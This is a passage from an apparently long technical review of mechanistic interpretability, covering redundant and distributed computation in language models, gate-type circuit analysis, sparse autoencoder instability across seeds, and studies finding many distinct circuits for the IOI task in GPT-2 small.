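Suppose three researchers study the two-out-of-three system. One publishes the circuit {A, B}, another {A, C} and the third {B, C}. Each circuit reproduces the behaviour when run alone, but fails if either of its components is removed. The behaviour occurs when at least two components are active, and all three circuits follow from that rule. They are therefore not rival mechanisms, and their differences don't show that the system lacks a definite mechanism. Finding several sufficient circuits is not, on its own, evidence against a single correct account of the whole system.

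In the same system, a circuit can pass the tests that need less computation and still be incomplete. The circuit {A, B} passes the faithfulness test because it produces the behaviour alone. It also passes the test that many researchers now use in place of full completeness, because removing it leaves only C and the behaviour stops. Yet it omits C, which plays the same role as A and B. The original completeness test from Wang and colleagues detects this omission. When we remove A from both the circuit and the full system, the circuit has only B and fails, while the full system still has B and C and succeeds.

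### Gates inside real circuits

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, apply this kind of logic to circuits. They classify each component's incoming connections by whether their signals combine as an AND gate, an OR gate or an ADDER. In an ADDER, each connection contributes independently.

Noising one connection at a time misses OR gates, denoising one at a time misses AND gates, and both detect ADDERs. This rule generalizes the asymmetry that Heimersheim and Nanda warned about.

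Chen and colleagues checked this on a toy transformer with one layer and two heads. In the AND and OR versions, each head outputs 1, and x is the sum of the outputs of the heads that remain. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

- AND: the output is ReLU(x − 1), which is 1 for x = 2 and 0 otherwise.
- OR: the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is 0 for x = 0 and 1 otherwise.
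- ADDER: one head outputs 1.5 instead, and the output is simply x, so it is 2.5 with both heads and 1 or 1.5 with one.

They then ran three automated methods for finding circuits. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal matters. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection while all the others stay in place. EdgePruning learns by optimisation which connections to keep. With noising, all three found both heads in the AND and ADDER versions. In the OR version, EAP found neither head, and the other two found one each. ACDC removes the first head it tests for good, because removing it changes nothing, and the second head then becomes indispensable. Which head ACDC keeps depends only on the order of the search, and which one EdgePruning keeps depends only on the random starting values.

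The smallest faithful circuit therefore needs every AND and ADDER connection but only one from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage needs every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND gate. The first is a minimal path set and the second is a minimal cut set, both extended to signals that add.

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose searching with both noising and denoising. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDERs. They tested this sorting in GPT-2 small on the IOI task by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. Removing one OR connection did little damage, but this is weaker evidence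 because the sorting had already selected connections whose individual removal has little effect.

The gates also partly explained the IOI circuit. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads (which continue patterns from earlier in the text) feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. The three name movers fed the output through an ADDER.

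Combining the two interventions made the results more repeatable. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, two EdgePruning results differed by about 90 fewer connections on average when the search used both interventions. Some of the apparent disagreement between circuits therefore came from which OR connection each search happened to keep. Removing the circuits found with both interventions also did more damage. However, these circuits were no more faithful than those found by noising alone, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes the practical benefit hard to demonstrate.

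Two-out-of-three gates are a problem for this sorting. Noising one connection still leaves two signals, and denoising one connection restores only one, so neither changes the gate's output. A gradient method would miss all three connections. A greedy search in the order A, B, C would discard A and keep B and C under both interventions, so the sorting would label B and C an ADDER. One can write the gate as an OR of three ANDs, but only by adding intermediate steps that may not exist as separate parts of the network.

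### Mueller's argument

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has adopted the counterfactual test along with its weaknesses. Most methods intervene on one component at a time, so they systematically miss redundant causes. A researcher who doesn't test combinations has no guarantee of finding the full mechanism, but testing them all is infeasible. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and if three heads form an OR gate, the output doesn't change until all three are removed.

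Mueller argues that the components missed by single ablations may not be random, which makes the omissions harder to accept in exchange for a manageable search. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will hide those kinds in particular, and the resulting picture of the network will be biased as well as incomplete. Effects in networks are matters of degree, but this doesn't help much because researchers usually reduce them to a yes or no by setting a threshold and leaving out whatever falls below it.

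He classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and says that simple ablations would reveal the main cause but not its backup. This is true only if the backup's repair is partial, as it usually is in practice. If the repair is perfect, an ordinary ablation reveals neither, as the table above shows, and the researcher can see the main cause only by holding the backup fixed. The IOI backups are also not pure cases of preemption, because they contribute a little in the intact model and their response is graded.

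Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He expected the contributions of most components with the same effect to add together, in which case each is detectable. Experiments by Chen and colleagues partly support this expectation. Chen and colleagues found connections in GPT-2 small that behave like OR gates, but ADDERs contributed considerably more to the output than either of the other types.

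Chains of causes pose a second difficulty. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because without it the hiker would have been in no danger. Counterfactual dependence is therefore not transitive. In a network, removing component A can leave the output unchanged even though A strongly affects component B and B strongly affects the output.

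Mueller cites Halpern's result that transitivity is guaranteed if A can bring about every value that B can take and every causal path from A to the output runs through B. Single heads and neurons will rarely meet these conditions, because many other components influence B and many paths go around it. The entire residual stream after a layer is the right kind of bottleneck, but it is too large to interpret as one component.

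This matters for circuits that keep a component only if it affects the final output. An earlier study had produced such a circuit for how Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list. The circuit included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that feeds into it. Mueller ran the same search again with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's answer. This search found a chain from features that detect particular numbers to features for lists of numbers and then for increasing sequences. The first circuit had left out how the model recognises a sequence. However, keeping every such local dependence would soon make a circuit too large to understand, so Mueller recommends keeping only some of them.

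### Does robustness break modularity?

Biologists met the same problem when they began to delete genes. Boone's *Robustness and Modularity* describes and disputes a radical conclusion that the philosopher Sandra Mitchell drew from this problem. Her conclusion concerns modularity, the assumption that one can change a single causal relationship in a system without changing the others. In James Woodward's version, a causal model has one equation for each variable that depends on others. The model is modular if each equation holds under some range of interventions on its inputs, and if setting a variable from outside disrupts only that variable's own equation.

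Mitchell points out that up to 30 per cent of gene knockouts in mice produce little or no visible change. Sometimes a spare copy of the gene takes over, which is a minor difficulty because researchers can knock out the copy as well. But if nothing changes even then, she argues, the genetic network may have reorganised itself so that other genes interact in new ways. One intervention would then have altered several causal relationships. She concludes that such systems are not modular and require new concepts of causation.

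Boone's first answer is that many of these knockouts have effects that nobody has noticed. The German Mouse Clinic examined more than 80 knockout lines and found previously unknown changes in 95 per cent of them. In one line, mice that seemed normal in a long series of tests had a gland defect, which researchers discovered only because the animals stayed wet unusually long after a swim.

His main reply is that where robustness is real, it often comes from feedback control, which is compatible with modularity. He describes experiments on Purkinje cells, neurons that fire in characteristic bursts. When researchers partly blocked the sodium current that drives the bursts, the cells kept bursting. The block changed the shape of the electrical spike, which reduced the opposing potassium current by about half and kept the net current roughly the same. Each relationship between the variables stayed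 intact, and the potassium current changed because it is causally downstream of the sodium current. Mouse cells that lacked the gene for one type of sodium channel also kept bursting, but through slower changes, including a larger calcium current.

Neither account fits a transformer's forward pass. Mitchell's reorganisation can't happen because ablation leaves the weights unchanged, so every later head and MLP layer computes the same function on a different input. The network therefore satisfies Woodward's condition by construction, because an ablation replaces one component's equation and leaves the others unchanged. Boone's feedback can't happen either, because signals run only from earlier layers to later ones. Self-repair must come from fixed functions that receive new inputs, which resembles the quick response of the Purkinje cells but without the feedback loop.

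This holds for one pass through fixed weights. When a model writes a long answer, each token becomes part of the input for the next. This creates a loop in which the model could correct a mistake that an ablation caused. If developers resume training after removing a component, the weights also change, which is closer to what Mitchell had in mind.

Modularity can also seem to fail in a simplified circuit, even though it holds in the network. Suppose a circuit diagram includes a name mover and a backup but no arrow between them. Ablating the name mover increases the backup's contribution, as if the intervention had disturbed an unrelated part. Boone points out in a note that where an unknown mechanism links two variables, the diagram was missing an arrow. In a transformer, a missing arrow is always the correct explanation for this apparent failure.

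Part of Mitchell's argument still holds. She also warned that robustness makes it hard to infer a system's normal structure from how it behaves after damage, and this is just as true of a perfectly modular network.

### When causes leave no correlation

The causal faithfulness condition, which is separate from the faithfulness of an explanation, raises the same problem for statistical data. Under this condition, every statistical independence among a set of variables, including any that appears when we hold some of them fixed, follows from the causal graph. Researchers who infer causes from correlations need the condition because without it they could not infer anything about causes from an absence of correlation.

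The textbook violation has two paths that cancel. Let X affect Y directly with strength α, and also through a middle variable M, with strength β from X to M and γ from M to Y. Ignoring noise:

Y = αX + γM, with M = βX

Y = (α + βγ)X

If α = −βγ, X has no overall effect on Y, and the two are uncorrelated even though two causal paths connect them. Anti-erasure also involves two opposing paths. In the earlier example, α = 1 and βγ = −0.7, so their sum is 0.3. Complete erasure would bring the sum to 0.

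The usual defence of the condition is that exact cancellation has probability zero if the strengths are spread at random over a continuous range. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, replies that the causal systems people encounter are not drawn at random. Rational numbers also have probability zero in a random draw from the number line, yet people use them routinely. Evolution favours organisms whose internal processes balance. Some sea slugs in estuaries, for example, keep the salt level in their cells steady across a wide range of outside salinity, so the two levels are uncorrelated even though the outside level affects the inside one in several ways.

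Gradient descent does not draw weights at random either, so the probability-zero argument is no more reliable for trained networks. Judging by the evidence on self-repair, though, compensation in language models is usually partial and varies from prompt to prompt, unlike the stable balance in Andersen's slugs. Andersen's point about merely apparent violations is more relevant. If two paths nearly cancel and the remainder is smaller than the measurement error, an investigator can't distinguish this from exact cancellation. The same is true if the remainder falls below the threshold for including components in a circuit.

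Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, argues that cancelling paths are the wrong model for self-regulating systems. His example is the Watt governor on a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, spinning balls swing outward and close a valve, which reduces the steam and slows the engine. A brief change in workload therefore affects the speed only briefly. Its influence fades along a chain of causes, as in the case of the hiker, rather than being offset by a second path. The argument from improbable coincidences therefore doesn't apply, and such failures should be common. Weinberger does not think they are harmful, as long as researchers use one model for the short term and another for the settled state. He also thinks that Boone, who attributes the difficulty to causal loops, doesn't explain how to read a graph that contains them. Weinberger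 unfolds the loop in time, with a new copy of each variable at every step.

An unfolded graph of this kind resembles a transformer, with layers in place of time steps. A disturbance in an early layer could fade in the same way before it reaches the output. But the governor applies the same correction at every step, while each layer of a transformer normally has its own weights, so the architecture doesn't guarantee that later layers will counteract the disturbance.

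Weinberger mentions deterministic relationships as another source of failure. Redundancy in networks can easily produce such relationships. Suppose two heads always carry the same signal and both feed the output. Once we know one head's signal, knowing the other's doesn't help us predict the output, so the second head looks irrelevant in the data even though it is causally connected to the output.

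The violations Andersen describes cause the most trouble when investigators don't yet know the causal graph, because they can't tell which intervention would expose the hidden connection. Interpretability researchers are better placed because they know every connection in the network and can freeze any component. They can therefore recover the direct effect of a head even when a later neuron cancels its influence. But they don't know in advance which connections matter for a given behaviour, and a search that ranks components by the effect of removing each one alone will miss some of these connections for the same reason that correlations do.

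## Distributed representations: many parts carrying one piece of information

Removing one component can also change little because it carries only a small share of the signal. In this case, no backup compensates for the loss and no opposing path cancels its effect. A single ablation can't distinguish this from redundancy, even though the network may have no spare capacity.

### Local and distributed codes

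In a local code, each piece of information has its own unit. For example, one neuron might be active when the text is in French, and no other neuron would carry that information. In a distributed code, a pattern of activity across many units carries the information. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) divides this older idea into composition and superposition. In composition, neurons that each represent one simple property jointly represent something more complex, as when a "red" neuron and a "round" neuron are both active for a tomato.

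In superposition, a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons, so the features must share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. A network kept only the two most important features when the features often occurred together, but networks could store more than two when each feature was rare.

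Three colours are enough to illustrate this, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also uses colours as its example. The arrows for red, green and blue lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. We measure each colour by how far the activation points along its arrow, counting negative values as zero. If only red is present, red measures 1, while green and blue each measure −0.5, which counts as zero. If red and green are both present, their arrows partly cancel and each measures only 0.5. Researchers call this error interference, and it does little harm if the colours rarely occur together.

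Each axis of the plane gives the value of one neuron. If red's arrow lies along the first axis, the first neuron also has a nonzero value for green and blue. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition.

### When a shared signal becomes redundant

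Here, a signal is distributed if each part carries a share of it and no part is enough alone. It is redundant if the parts together supply more of it than the network needs. The same neurons can fit either description, depending on how much of the signal the decision requires.

Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the right answer's score, and the model gives that answer if the total exceeds the wrong answer's score.

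| Wrong answer's score | Margin | Neurons needed to keep the right answer | Removals needed to flip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 |
| 6.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 6.5 | 4 | 7 |

Each neuron carries a tenth of the signal in every row, and only the margin differs between rows. The network needs all ten neurons in the first row but can lose any six in the last, so two groups of four with no neuron in common could each produce the answer there. A researcher who measures the logit difference would see it fall by 1 with each removal in all three rows, but one who checks only the answer would see no change in the last row until the seventh removal.

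Information theory defines redundancy differently. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) divides what two signals X and Y reveal about a target into four parts:

total information = unique to X + unique to Y + redundant + synergistic

If X and Y are both copies of the target, all the information is redundant. If X and Y are two fair coin flips and the target is 1 exactly when they differ, all the information is synergistic, because neither X nor Y alone gives any information about the target. These quantities describe what an observer could learn from the signals, which may differ from what the network needs. If the ten neurons above always rise and fall together, an observer could learn as much from one as from all ten, yet in the first row the network fails unless all ten are present.

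*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranks attention heads from most synergistic to most redundant. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), ablating synergistic heads disproportionately harms performance on complex tasks, which is some evidence that the statistical measure tracks causal importance. But the ranking uses only how the size of each head's output varies from token to token, so it can't show whether two heads carry the same message.

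In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) studied a transformer specially built with units that compute "A and B". Removing any one of these units barely changed the model's loss, but removing all of them raised it by 0.65 nats. To distinguish repeated signals from varied ones, Oskin then removed one layer's units and put back their combined output, simplified to a limited number of directions. At the first layer, four directions restored 95 per cent of the effect, so many units there were repeating a few signals. Two of the last layers needed about 256 directions, so their units carried many different signals.

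This test detects repetition, but repeated parts can still be necessary. If a hundred neurons write in the same direction, that one direction is enough to reconstruct their output, even if the decision depends on all hundred.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

The interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, and the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons did not change the answer. This shows that the first 18 neurons affect the answer, but not how many of them are necessary or whether others would do as well. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) responded to this demonstration by testing all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons.

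Yavuz studied smaller models and changed neurons only at the last token of the prompt. The margin was the logit of the right answer minus the logit of one alternative.

In the first task, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Zeroing the twelve selected neurons cut the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to the effect of zeroing them together, and zeroing the group had a similar effect on ten new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons help the model recall capitals.

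However, when Yavuz gave the neurons the values they had on other capital questions, the margin hardly moved, even when the other question had a different correct letter. The neurons' values were nearly constant across questions. They typically had a size of 2.53 and differed by only 0.12 from their average on the other questions. Zeroing the neurons had removed a constant that the answer depended on. Yavuz found no evidence that they carried anything specific to Paris, so their additive effects are not evidence of a distributed code for the answer.

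The second task required two steps. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model must identify Simba, the "bridge", and then Scar. Yavuz copied in activations from the simpler question of who the main character is. An answer counted as flipped if the model then ranked the first token of "Simba" above that of "Scar". For each question in each model, Yavuz selected twelve neurons, tested every subset, and looked for two disjoint subsets (sharing no neurons) that each flipped the answer.

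| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by patching all twelve | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Smallest flipping subset: median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Smallest flipping subset: *The Lion King* | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Questions with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 | 7 | 7 |

Patching twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. The selected groups also had much weaker effects on other questions, unlike the neurons in the capital task.

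Disjoint flipping subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Of the 28 cases that the full group flipped, 15 had a margin below 4, and 13 of those had disjoint subsets. Only 4 of the 13 cases with larger margins did. Yavuz calls this exploratory, because the cut-off of 4 was chosen after looking at the Qwen results, and the questions with large margins may differ in other ways. Still, the pattern fits the ten-neuron example. When the margin is small, a few neurons are enough to flip the answer, so the remaining neurons may include a second group that can also flip it.

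These subsets are minimal only among the twelve neurons that Yavuz selected, so they are not the model's whole circuit. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets from logits alone. Yavuz checked four subsets by letting Qwen write out its answer to the *Lion King* question. All four produced "Simba", but they had two neurons in common.

### Breaking an answer and producing one

A subset that flips the answer when changed is closer to a cut set than to a path set, so disjoint subsets of this kind aren't necessarily separate routes to "Scar". An AND gate, for example, has two disjoint cut sets, one for each input, but only one way to produce its output.

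Suppose that removing either of two disjoint subsets, K or L, flips the answer from right to wrong. This is evidence against K and L being separate routes to the right answer. Removing K leaves L and everything else outside K intact, but the right answer is still lost, so L is not an independent route to it. The same reasoning applies to K.

Yavuz's patching complicates this argument because it inserted new values as well as removing old ones. On average, it raised the bridge's logit about as much as it lowered the right answer's, so the new values in K could have outweighed a route through L that still worked. Patching from a different two-step question also cut the margin sharply, so part of the effect was disruption that did not depend on information about Simba. Disjoint flipping subsets show that there are several ways to break or redirect an answer. To find separate routes, a researcher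 would have to keep one subset, disable the alternatives, and check whether the right answer remains.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. These neurons, each in a different layer, make words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". They removed all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except four that matter on many kinds of prompt, and then tried all 64 subsets of the six. They used KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes, to measure how far the next-token probabilities moved from the original.

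Averaged over 100 prompts, the divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons present and 4.56 with none. Removing any one neuron left it at 0.06 or 0.07. The strongest neuron alone gave 0.68. Adding its best partner lowered this to 0.07, and three of the other four partners brought it below 0.5. One pair without the strongest neuron gave about 0.2. So at least two pairs with no neuron in common could each preserve most of the prediction.

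This is much better evidence of redundancy than disjoint flipping subsets, but it applies only within those six layers, with the rest of the model intact. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting" and found that it varies between groups. In a group of seven neurons that copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

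If a network stores features in superposition, single neurons may be the wrong units for an explanation. Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. The researchers treat each direction as a feature. An SAE starts from random weights set by a number called a seed, so an obvious check is to train it again with another seed.

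Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their 131,000 features. For a smaller dictionary on Pythia-160M, the figure was 42 per cent. Two features counted as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reported a higher figure, 0.80, on Pythia-160M. But this was the average similarity of matched features, not the share above a threshold, and they had chosen the training settings that gave the most consistent results. With an average of 0.80, many features could still have no good match.

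In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, varying only the seed. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at around 8 per cent.

The features that reappear tend to be more common and more important. Song and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.96 for the most frequently active features and 0.51 for the rarest. Gerasimov and colleagues found that deleting stable features from the SAE's reconstruction harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones.

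The individual directions of the unstable features changed between seeds, but together they spanned nearly the same region of activation space each time, so these features are not just noise. Similarly, two surveyors can choose different axes for a flat map and still agree on every location. Gerasimov's team reproduced this effect in artificial data with 20 features lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the plane but not the individual features.

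Even a perfectly stable dictionary can allow more than one exact description of the same activation. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1), and the activation is (2, 1). This equals both 2a + b and a + c. Both descriptions are exact and use two features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that such ambiguity can arise in general. On Pythia-160M, the paper's standard SAEs had an average dictionary similarity of 0.81, but on a given input, the features active in both SAEs made up only 40 per cent of those active in either. With 40 active features in each, that means about 23 in common. Allowing features to have negative weights raised the overlap from 40 to 63 per cent, though the reconstructions became slightly less accurate.

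In all these experiments the language model stays fixed, and only the tool for describing it changes. Differences between SAEs are therefore not evidence that the model has several mechanisms, but they do limit what researchers can claim about it. The claim that the model uses a particular plane may hold for every seed even when the claim that it uses two particular features does not, and researchers can test the claim about the plane by ablating all of it. A plausible label also doesn't show that a feature is real. Gerasimov's team found that features from a GPT-2 with random weights could also get high scores for their automatic explanations, though very few of those features reappeared with another seed.

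Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of what the model truly uses. Nelson and colleagues are stricter, arguing that if two SAEs suggest different mechanisms, "they surely cannot both be correct". This is too strong, because both can be correct if their features describe the same plane and predict the same results from interventions on it, much as two maps with different axes can both be correct. If they predict different results, at least one is wrong.

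## Many different circuits for one behaviour

Two sparse autoencoders can disagree about individual features and still describe the same plane. Searches for circuits disagree too, and it is harder to tell whether their results describe the same thing. Researchers usually write about "the" IOI circuit, as if GPT-2 small had exactly one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, call this assumption the functional anisotropy hypothesis: each function of a network has a unique or nearly unique internal mechanism. They argue that it is false. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who sorted connections into gates.)

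Two other studies from 2026 also found many circuits for one behaviour. Makou and colleagues concluded that their circuits differed in structure but performed the same computation. Mahale, in *Explanation Multiplicity*, concluded that the circuits did not succeed on the same prompts. All three studies measure overlap as the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in either.

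### Searching for a circuit unlike the last one

Chen, Jin and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 small, which has about 32,500 connections if each head's inputs count separately. Their search gives every connection a mask that either keeps or removes it. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to reduce

loss = task error + size penalty + completeness penalty + overlap penalty

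The completeness penalty favours circuits whose removal stops the behaviour. The overlap penalty is new, and it penalises a later search for each connection that an earlier circuit already uses. The researchers then zero-ablated everything outside the circuit and checked whether the circuit still ranked the right name higher. They call a subgraph that can work alone in this way a "sheaf", but it fits this report's definition of a circuit.

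For IOI, Chen and his co-authors found a circuit A with 1,158 connections and a circuit B with 1,289. Both circuits chose the right name on every prompt, and they shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. The researchers describe this as close to chance, but it is roughly twice the overlap expected by chance, since two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 connections.

The penalty accounts for much of the difference. Without it, two searches that differed only in their random starting values found circuits that overlapped by 18.5 per cent. On the other test sets, which covered grammar and Python documentation, overlap was 5 to 11 per cent with the penalty and 20 to 26 per cent without it. The 4.1 per cent figure therefore shows how different two working circuits can be when a search is designed to separate them, but they usually differ less.

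A and B overlap by 64 per cent in their components, which is more than in their connections. But A uses 68 per cent of all components and B uses 73 per cent, so two random sets of those sizes would overlap by about 54 per cent. Shared components are also weak evidence of a shared algorithm. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and the reasoning benchmark ARC, whereas circuits made of neurons are specific to their task.

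The team next ran 20 searches for IOI with the penalty. Together the circuits used 7,382 connections, and only 11 appeared in all of them. Chen, Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that the searches do not converge on a common core, but the 11 connections look like a small one. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly share no connection, and a circuit of these 11 alone still gave the right name more than 90 per cent of the time.

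When the researchers removed A from the full model, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though the damaged model still had 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections. As with Yavuz's neuron subsets, this is evidence against treating A and B as independent routes. It also weakens the claim that both circuits, unlike the backups of the Hydra effect, are active alternatives in the normal model. The evidence is not conclusive, because the damaged model also contained thousands of other connections that could have interfered with B.

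### Why many subgraphs reach the same answer

The paper also offers a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose each connection e makes a fixed contribution J(e) to the outputs that a researcher measures. Then, approximately,

output of a circuit = constant + sum of J(e) over its connections

The proof has four steps.

1. Count the possible circuits of a given size. There are enormously many.
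2. Divide the range of each measured output into small intervals. If there are more circuits than combinations of intervals, at least two circuits must fall into the same combination, so their outputs are nearly equal.
3. Use the margin. If the right answer leads by γ and no logit moves by as much as γ/2, the right answer still leads.
4. Count how many circuits overlap heavily with any given one. If a combination of intervals contains more circuits than that, two of them must have low overlap.

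There are about 10^1,900 ways to choose 1,000 connections from 32,500. With only ten intervals per output, step 2 therefore works for up to about 1,900 measured outputs, or 1,900 prompts if the researcher measures one logit difference on each. GPT-2 has about 50,000 logits, so a researcher who wants to match all of them exceeds the limit with a single prompt. Alternative circuits may still exist in that case, but the counting argument no longer guarantees them.

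The proof has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that contributions add linearly, which is reasonable for small changes to the model but doubtful when isolating a circuit removes 97 per cent of the connections. Second, step 2 shows only that two circuits agree with each other. Both could be wrong, so the theorem separately assumes that their outputs are close to the full model's. The theorem explains why low overlap is unsurprising, but only the experiments can show that GPT-2 contains such circuits.

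### The three-connection core

From the 11 shared connections, Chen, Jin and colleagues extracted an even smaller circuit. It is a single chain:

input → MLP 0 → head 10.7 → output

These three connections, run alone, selected the right name on 86.7 per cent of prompts. The researchers also removed them from the otherwise intact model.

| Core connections removed | Right name preferred |
|---|---|
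| None | 100.0% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Here the first cut does almost nothing and the second is ruinous, which is the pattern of a two-out-of-three gate. If the three links instead carried one signal in series, like a chain, cutting any of them should stop the signal, and a second cut should do no further damage.

A third cut does no further damage, which counts against the idea that each cut shrinks the margin until the second pushes the right answer below the wrong one. That idea also requires each link to add a separate share to the answer, which links in a single chain can't do. A better explanation is that the links have other uses, so a second cut could matter through side branches. MLP 0 feeds almost every later component, and head 10.7 feeds the last layers as well as the output. Even so, it would be a strange coincidence for three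 different pairs to end within 0.3 percentage points of each other. In one pair, both connections belong to head 10.7, so its few remaining links to later components would have to make the model favour the wrong name on two thirds of prompts. Chen, Jin and colleagues do not explain the pattern, and it could be an artefact of how the masked model runs. Repeating the test with logit differences and another kind of ablation would help to decide whether it is.

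The presence of head 10.7 is also odd, because it is a negative name mover, which in the intact model pushes *down* the name it attends to. Its wiring may explain how it could produce the right answer alone. A head's query and key inputs determine where it attends, and its value input determines what it copies. The core supplies only the value input. With nothing to distinguish positions, the head should attend equally to every word so far. It would then push "John" down twice, once for each time it appears, and "Mary" down once, leaving "Mary" ahead. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, the core solves the task with a shortcut, using a head that works against the right answer in the intact model.

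When the researchers forbade all three connections in the core, their search found no circuit above 80 per cent accuracy, which suggested that the core was essential. They then split the prompts into two groups by the order of the names and found good circuits without the core for each group. They concluded that no part of the core is indispensable. But the split makes the task easier, because the answer is always the first name in the prompt in one group and always the second in the other. A circuit could therefore succeed by always outputting the name in the same position, without detecting which name occurs twice.

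### Different structure, same computation

Researchers can test whether a difference between two circuits matters by running each circuit on the other's inputs. Makou and colleagues did this for a simple copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and the model must continue with the target. In four conditions, the rule stays the same but the words in each prompt come from a different frequency band, from rare to very common. A fifth condition samples words by their natural frequency.

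They ran ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They drew three fresh samples of prompts for each condition, which gave 75 circuits.

The models seemed to treat rare and common words differently, judging by the structure of their circuits. Circuits for the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits for different bands, by 1 to 3 percentage points. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words scored 92 per cent on more common words, but those found on more common words scored 72 per cent on rarer ones.

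The functional tests gave little support to this interpretation. Averaged over all bands, a circuit was only about 2 or 3 percentage points less accurate on other bands than on its own. Repeated searches within one band could find circuits that shared as few as 21 per cent of their connections, yet each circuit did equally well on the other's test prompts. In the four larger models, keeping only the connections found in all five conditions reduced accuracy, but keeping those found in at least three recovered 99 per cent or more of the loss. Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits look specialized but their differences correspond to no difference in what they compute.

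Another of their tests is harder to interpret. They added the connections found for only one band to the strict core and measured the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on that band and 73 on the others, so the added connections helped on the other bands too. But in all five models, the gain on the circuit's own band equals the gap between the strict core and the full circuit. In the larger models, adding the connections common to most bands also closes this gap. If both results hold, two separate sets of connections can each complete the core, which would be real redundancy. The gain could also equal the gap because they added every connection outside the core, including those found for several bands.

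The team then patched the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into a run on another, using prompts from the same band or different bands. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94 per cent of the time, and whether the bands matched made almost no difference. This shows that these models represent the answer in the same format for rare and common words. It is weaker evidence of how they find the answer, because the swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24, where the answer may already be in the stream.

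To check whether their negative result could be due to insensitive tests, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy from the prompt or to ignore it and use a memorized table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the copying rule depended on attention heads and the table rule on MLP layers. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for repeated searches on one rule, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are this distinct.

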